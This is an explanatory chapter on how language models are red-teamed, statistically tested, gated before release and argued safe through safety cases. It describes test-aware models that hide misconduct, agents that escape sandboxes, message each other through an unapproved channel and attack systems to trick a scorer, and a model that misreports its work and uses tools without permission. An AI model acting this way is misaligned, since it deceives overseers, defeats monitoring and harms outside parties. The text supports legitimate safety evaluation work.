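The last case was an ordinary vulnerability. The product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video tool, and the product's developers updated the tool and cut it off from the network. In the other four cases, developers can tell from the recorded weakness that training went wrong, but not which examples or rewards to change.

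Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of what Bullwinkel and colleagues call a break-fix cycle, in which it red-teamed the models, retrained them to correct what the testers found, and red-teamed them again. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a correction can introduce new risks, so later rounds have to look for more than the old failures. In Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments, training on scenarios that resembled the tests did little to improve the model's conduct elsewhere, so a red team's successful prompts may make poor training data. Once a developer has trained on those prompts, they are also no longer a fair test.

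Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers who find a prompt that produces a harmful answer may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do it again. Testers also have little idea why it worked, and people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful at all. A conventional vulnerability, by contrast, is usually reproducible and explainable, and its severity is easy to judge.

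The Microsoft team therefore separates red-teaming, which can uncover kinds of harm nobody had thought of, from benchmarks, which measure known harms so that models can be compared. It does not expect to make AI systems completely secure. It aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and predicts that prompt injection will follow the buffer overruns of the early 2000s, which layered defences have largely contained but not eliminated. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and argued that companies and governments verge on "security theater" when they present red-teaming as a remedy for every risk.

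### The arithmetic of no failures

Suppose the testers find nothing. For the repaired greeting function, one successful test settles how it handles that input. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so it can pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. The question is then how high the failure rate p could be, given n trials without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, and the conventional 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

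```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  −ln(0.05)/n  ≈  3/n
```

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If people use the product a million times a day, a rate at that bound would mean 1,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the testers cannot tell from these trials. To lower the bound to one failure a day, they would need about 3 million clean trials.

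Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent, and they often are not. Say the testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each of them 100 times, and the model always fails on 1 percent of the prompts that users send and never on the rest. Its failure rate is 1 percent, ten times the calculated bound. Repeating a prompt gives no new information about this kind of failure, so the testers effectively have only 30 trials. The chance that all 30 prompts miss the bad 1 percent is 0.99^30, or 74 percent, so the testers will most likely see no failures in 3,000 runs.

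The bound also applies only to the test conditions. Users write different prompts from testers, and the released product may have other tools or another system prompt. An attacker will change the wording until something works.

When a tester deliberately searches for failures, the number found does not measure how often users will meet them. If it takes 10,000 variations to find one prompt that breaks the model, the discovery proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. An unsuccessful search shows only that this method of searching found no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searching by optimisation can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice and miss behaviour that will occur.

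### Failures that appear once in ten thousand answers

A small test can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to get round their safety training. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled its tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Qwen 2.5 also scored 1.6 percent on the first test but 63.9 percent on the second, so only the larger test showed a difference between the two models.

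The longer test's results depend heavily on the accuracy of the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63 percent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The lowest result, 17.9 percent for Olmo 3, suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often than that, at least with Olmo's answers.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers by adding a pattern to its activations, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

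```
estimate = average over samples of   harmful (1 or 0) × P_original(answer) / P_steered(answer)
```

Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the steered copy gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, and each is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would produce no harmful answer in 95 percent of attempts. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It needs access to the model's activations and probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models. It also estimates the risk of only one request at a time, and an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

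Researchers study increasingly rare failures because AI systems are used so many times. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of a billion people running agents continuously, in which case even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst of many requests from a few. For each request in a small set they measured its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as the set grew. If p is the highest probability to expect among n requests, their model amounts to this, with constants c and k that they fit to the ten highest values:

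```
−log p  =  c / n^k
```

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 10^6 chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10^5 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, and under the formula it shrinks by another sixth with every further tenfold increase in requests. For 10,000 requests it is about 4.17, or one chance in 15,000, and for 100,000 it is about 3.47, or one in 3,000. The developer can calculate these risks without having seen a bad answer.

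The team tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent over all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining misses must have been large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. This matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

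Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which is quick to calculate, rather than the combined probability of all useful answers. Jones and colleagues checked the method at up to 1,000 times the sample size, while the companies serve billions of requests. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source. Real attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it, so Jones and colleagues suggest building the small set from records of past use.

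### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The team uses the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then checks the forecast against real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcome.

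The team compared the method with OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. The usual test was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Because its prompts were chosen for causing failures, they give the developer little information about how often failures happen.

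Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but part of that may only reflect that some misbehaviours are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, simply guessing that rates would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall. The replays were more accurate than that guess mainly where rates did change, in 8 of 11 categories.

The team's forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a faithful environment, and they have since changed the software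 they thought was responsible.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, the team used another model to simulate the tools. When that model had access to the original records and code, a third model could not tell the simulated runs from real ones, and mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time. Without that access, the third model made this mistake 11.6 percent of the time.

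Outside researchers cannot get OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates are still useful to someone who would otherwise have none.

None of this reliably catches the rarest failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted only that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003 percent of ChatGPT traffic, which is the 3/n bound for 100,000 clean conversations. New abilities could also bring new failures, which old conversations would miss because they never called on those abilities.

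### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model is also difficult because it may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. An ordinary program such as the greeting function can do this only if somebody writes the code for it, and a reviewer can find that code.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The replayed conversations looked much more like real use.

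*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

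Small choices in the method affected these scores. The real transcripts in such studies come from various models, and every judge found those written by Claude models more like real use than the others. The wording of the question also changed scores by up to 0.08. Since that is as large as many of the gaps between models, the ranking is less certain than the finding that all of them can usually tell tests from real use.

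A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. Li and colleagues treat their score as an upper limit, assuming the model answers honestly. What models write in their reasoning gives a lower limit. Apollo Research found that o3 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 2.3 percent of samples before training against covert action and 4.5 percent afterwards. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. Such reasoning also became more common during an OpenAI training run that aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training, so developers may not be able to avoid the effect by changing their safety methods.

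A model's awareness that it is being tested can push a result either way. The model may behave well because it expects a grader, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests, but when researchers weakened the activation pattern that represented being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. Interfering with activations can have other effects, so the 8 percent is a rough figure, but the clean score clearly understated the model's misconduct.

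Clean trials can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, only 30 of 3,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The 3/n bound on its failure rate in real use is then almost 10 percent, rather than 0.1 percent. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit on that rate.

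### The argument that testing can never be enough

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a much stronger conclusion in his Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, calling alignment "a fool's errand".

1. People can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations, so there is no practical limit to the rules of behaviour it might have learned.
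2. Researchers can observe only a tiny part of these situations, whether they test the model or examine its inner workings. No model has ever had power over humanity, for example, so no test has covered that case.
3. Whatever they observe, infinitely many bad rules fit it as well as the good one does. "Tell humans the truth" and "tell humans the truth until I gain power on 1 January 2026, then lie" agree on all the evidence before that date.
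4. So nobody can know that a model has learned the good rule until it is too late.

The first premise is mathematically overstated, because a model with a limited input length can receive only a finite number of prompts. But that number is so large that the argument still holds. The third premise is correct. Arvan's date has passed, which eliminated one bad rule but left infinitely many with later dates.

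The argument proves only that tests cannot give certainty. Tests of aspirin cannot give it either, since their results also fit the rule that aspirin relieves headaches only until some date next year. Nelson Goodman used examples of this kind in the 1950s to show that evidence about the past never singles out one rule for the future. People still take aspirin because rules that fit the evidence equally well need not be equally probable. To get from "we cannot be certain" to "we cannot know", Arvan needs to show that the bad rules are likely.

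His reason is that models plan strategically and that hiding a bad goal is the best way to pursue it. This claim about what training produces needs its own evidence. There is some evidence for less dramatic switches. Dubiński and colleagues' model behaved worse when a user mentioned a fishing trip, though no one had written that rule. Training is more likely to produce a rule such as "behave well during tests" than one triggered by an arbitrary date, because it rewards good conduct in situations that often resemble tests. Testers can look for such rules by making their tests resemble real use.

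Arvan recommends deterring bad behaviour in models as we do in people, with police, armies and social practices. But those institutions also rely on judgements about people made from limited evidence, and employers hire accountants without proof that they will behave well.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes the narrower claim that if a model can detect any sign that it is being tested, and can act differently when it does, no finite set of tests can distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only under test. Good results show only that the model behaves well in such tests. To show that the second kind can exist, he fine-tuned a small Llama model so that it complied when the prompt made clear that it was a test and behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. This took ordinary training and no special ability in the model,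 but it doesn't show that such models are common.

He thinks testing is useful because it finds real failures and can establish limits on a model's behaviour within the conditions it covers. In his view, evaluators need information from inside the model to go further. Wang and colleagues' persona pattern, for example, gave a warning before their misalignment test did.

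## Release gates for models that fail some of the time

After red-teaming, software companies use a release gate to decide whether a product ships. A system must pass this check before its makers train it further, use it internally or release it. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release did serious damage while the company was still testing it. Microsoft designed its gate for defects that are either present or absent, but a model may misbehave in one answer out of a thousand.

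### The Final Security Review and the bug bar

The last gate in the SDL is the Final Security Review, in which the central security team judges whether the software is ready for customers. Lipner and Howard place it two to six months before completion, when the code is stable and few changes other than security fixes remain.

The product team fills in a questionnaire and a reviewer interviews them. The reviewers then recheck every bug that was reported as a security flaw but later dismissed as harmless. They also check whether the product would withstand attacks that outsiders have recently found against similar software. A product team can add its own conditions. For example, if attackers concentrate on its product, it might hold back a new version until outsiders have gone some period without reporting a flaw that the version still contains. Besides a pass or fail, the review gives top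 management an estimate of how well the software will withstand attack.

Later versions of the SDL made the pass mark explicit with a "bug bar". At the start of a project, the team adopts a scale that grades security bugs by severity and chooses a grade at which no known bug may remain on release day. An overrun that lets a stranger on the internet run code on the machine is graded critical, the highest grade. A bug that only lets users crash their own copy of the program might rank low enough to ship. Microsoft advised teams never to lower the bar once they had set it, which matters most in the last weeks before a deadline.

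A bug bar suits source code because the team can list each known bug and cross it off once it is fixed. When the engineer has repaired the greeting function and the regression test passes, the team crosses off the overrun. With a model, reviewers have only a failure rate, which they have to estimate from a sample.

### A pass mark for a rate

Suppose the company building the email assistant decides that it must send a private file to the wrong person in fewer than one task in 1,000. Its gate demands 3,000 test runs without a single failure, which by the 3/n bound is just enough to support that claim with 95 percent confidence. A model with a true failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^3000:

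```
p = 0.1%      0.999^3000    ≈  0.05    passes 5% of the time
p = 0.05%     0.9995^3000   ≈  0.22    passes 22% of the time
p = 0.01%     0.9999^3000   ≈  0.74    passes 74% of the time
```

The first model, which is right at the limit, passes the gate only one time in 20, as intended. But the second model is twice as good as the company requires, and it is rejected about 78 percent of the time. Even the third, ten times better than the limit, is rejected more than a quarter of the time. The company therefore learns little from a rejection about whether its model is unacceptable or failed by chance.

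The company could tolerate a few failures or run more tests. The table shows how each choice affects a model at the limit and one that is twice as good.

| Gate | Model failing 0.1% of the time passes | Model failing 0.05% of the time is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs, no failures allowed | 5% | 78% |
| 3,000 runs, up to 3 failures allowed | 65% | 7% |
| 30,000 runs, up to 21 failures allowed | 5% | 5% |

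With 3,000 runs, the company can make one kind of mistake rare only by making the other common. It needs about ten times as many runs to make both rare. Each run costs money, and a person or an automatic judge has to assess it. An automatic judge's occasional false alarms could make even a perfect model fail the strictest gate, so people would have to check every flagged run.

Real gates also test for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. If a gate has 20 independent tests and each wrongly rejects a good model 5 percent of the time, a good model fails at least one 64 percent of the time. Many developers instead check whether the new model is worse than the old one, but chance affects that comparison too. If the old model fails 10 times in 10,000 runs and the new one 15 times, the new one looks 50 percent worse, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in that direction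 almost one time in five.

A failed gate is also harder to respond to. Microsoft's reviewers expect the team to fix the bug and find out why earlier checks missed it. After one failure in 3,000 runs, a model developer may have nothing to fix, and further training would produce a different model that needs all its tests again. Simply rerunning the gate is easier but much worse. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit passes only 5 percent of the time, but a developer who tries 14 times and reports the best result has about an even chance of getting it through. Unlike a regression test, a gate for a failure rate therefore needs the number of attempts set beforehand.

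Severity still matters, as it does for the bug bar, but each grade needs a tolerable failure rate instead of a ban. A company might accept one clumsy summary in 100 emails, but with heavy use even one leaked file in 1,000 tasks would be far too many. To show that leaks happen less than once in a billion tasks, the company would need 3 billion clean runs, and even those could be misleading if the model recognises tests. For failures that bad, limiting the assistant's permissions is a more practical protection than any pass mark.

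### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. The model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's process at the time had several stages. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use, in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, the company gave the new version to a small share of ChatGPT's users and compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

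The automated tests of OpenAI's April update generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they talked mainly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

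The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The trial with real users had the same weakness as the ratings reward, because both counted a pleased user as a success.

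A better pass mark would not have caught the fault, because the gate had no test for it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. Previously it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good, and planned an extra opt-in trial phase for some updates.

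The last commitment is the hardest to apply consistently, because a bug bar grades a fault by its description, and "slightly off" is barely a description. About six months after the promise, users' complaints, not a gate, led OpenAI to investigate the goblins.

### Harm before release

Release gates are based on the assumption that a product can do little harm until it ships. That is nearly always true of ordinary software, which its developers can run on an isolated machine. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cybersecurity capabilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of servers there and obtained credentials and a limited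 amount of private data. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that, according to OpenAI's technical report, "was not intended for release", so no release gate would have examined it.

OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often joined to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they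 could trick it.

The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the answers, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

OpenAI attributes the conduct partly to training. In one of the prototype's training runs, cheating by probing the surrounding computer systems became more frequent, and the rewards reinforced it. The company thinks the unapproved messaging came from training agents to work in teams on a shared task. Ordinary coding defects also contributed, since the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software around them. Engineers could fix those individually, and OpenAI reported at least one to the software's maker.

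The testers had also switched off protections that customers' versions have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. A release gate applied to the finished product would have tested this much safer version. But testers need to remove such protections to find out what a model can do, so the most dangerous moment may come well before release.

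In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the managers in charge of that response didn't understand the significance of the message channel. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the episode as a failure to act on several signs. Restarting the tests was in effect a release gate decision, and OpenAI made it without the most important information.

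OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system did not cover these tests in July. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The outside investigators cannot confirm it, because their agreement covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's plans to improve them.

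### Gates inside training

OpenAI then began to put gates earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, already allowed for this in extreme cases. A model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot ship until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies mainly to models it has released, and to internal ones only in some cases where a model might get round human oversight.

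In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI examined individual workloads before letting them restart and applied the strictest controls to models of the new Astra generation, which it thought might have critical cyber abilities. When monitors raise a serious alarm, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

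Under the new alarm rule, an unresolved doubt is enough to stop a run. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it shipped an update because the testers' doubts seemed too weak to stop it.

The new controls still left gaps. On 20 September an agent in training used a configuration mistake to get past the network restrictions and, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reached a public chatbot. According to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The report also describes a "control room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

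Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

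This is the clearest case of a release gate working on learned misbehaviour. Both faults concern conduct, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI had promised to treat problems of conduct as grounds for blocking a launch. Jain's remarks include no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or how much worse than its predecessor it would have to be before OpenAI refused to ship it.

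Companies let employees use a model between training and release, and this stage needs a gate too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored access on a limited basis. For Astra, it introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model behaves. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's own conduct.

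### Safety cases

A single pass mark cannot show whether several imperfect protections are good enough together. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most advanced models, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer divides a claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, and reviewers look for the weakest part.

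OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

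The guidelines call for evidence on three claims. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details. The table compares them with OpenAI's July account.

| Claim | Evidence the guidelines ask for | What went wrong in July |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to misbehave | Reviews of training tasks, by AI agents and by people; penalties for exploiting a test; limits on how often the model recognises tests | Rewards had reinforced cheating |
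| The model cannot get out | Attacks on the test environment by partly trained versions of the model, and on every service it can reach | A service inside the environment had unknown vulnerabilities |
| Somebody will notice and stop it | Monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and records that the model cannot alter | The monitors did not cover these tests |

The automatic graders also must not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

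Numbers can show how such a case fits together. Suppose a model tries to break out once in 10,000 runs, the environment holds 99 times out of 100, and the monitors stop nine out of ten of the attempts that get through:

```
1/10,000  ×  1/100  ×  1/10   =   1/10,000,000
```

One run in 10 million would then end in an escape that nobody stops. No practical number of tests could establish a rate that low directly, but the developer could test each of the three figures separately. Multiplying them is valid only if the protections fail independently, and in July they did not. When one agent found a way out, it told the others, so the environment failed for hundreds of agents at once. The monitors were also absent from all of those test runs. A reviewer would have to ask for evidence about shared failures as well as about each protection.

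According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines look for weak points of this sort by having someone other than the author of the safety case write a dissent, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. If a new vulnerability or other problem undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings after serious incidents.

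thezvi welcomed the list as far better than existing practice, but doubted that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts any argument that works by listing the remaining risks, because the list may be incomplete. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal use and release need separate arguments.

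### Who can open the gate

Where no law sets the release gate, a company that sets its own can also change it. This was true of Microsoft, whose security reviewers were independent of the product team but not of the company. Under later versions of the SDL, a team that could not satisfy the reviewers could take the dispute to senior executives. Customers who disagreed with the decision could at least test the finished software and report what they found.

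Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group can recommend safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. The company said it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective.

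Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument may be right about the world as a whole, but it undermines the gate, because a pause would hurt the company most when competition is close, and the policy now allows it to continue in those conditions.

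The later pauses are some evidence that companies will accept the drawbacks anyway. OpenAI stopped its training runs without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any safety incident. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, thinks this is not enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his view that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that an ordinary human error doesn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

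In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test claims much like those in a safety case, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors would detect it if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi considers the access credible and useful, but less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

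Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed gates that would apply to every company. As InfoCom reported on 1 December, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed one. For the first threshold, developers would have to show how well people can monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable. Common rules would answer the objection that a careful company loses ground by stopping. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the rules and what role governments would have.

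OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models have lower values. Perplexity is exact, unlike most tests of conduct. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.
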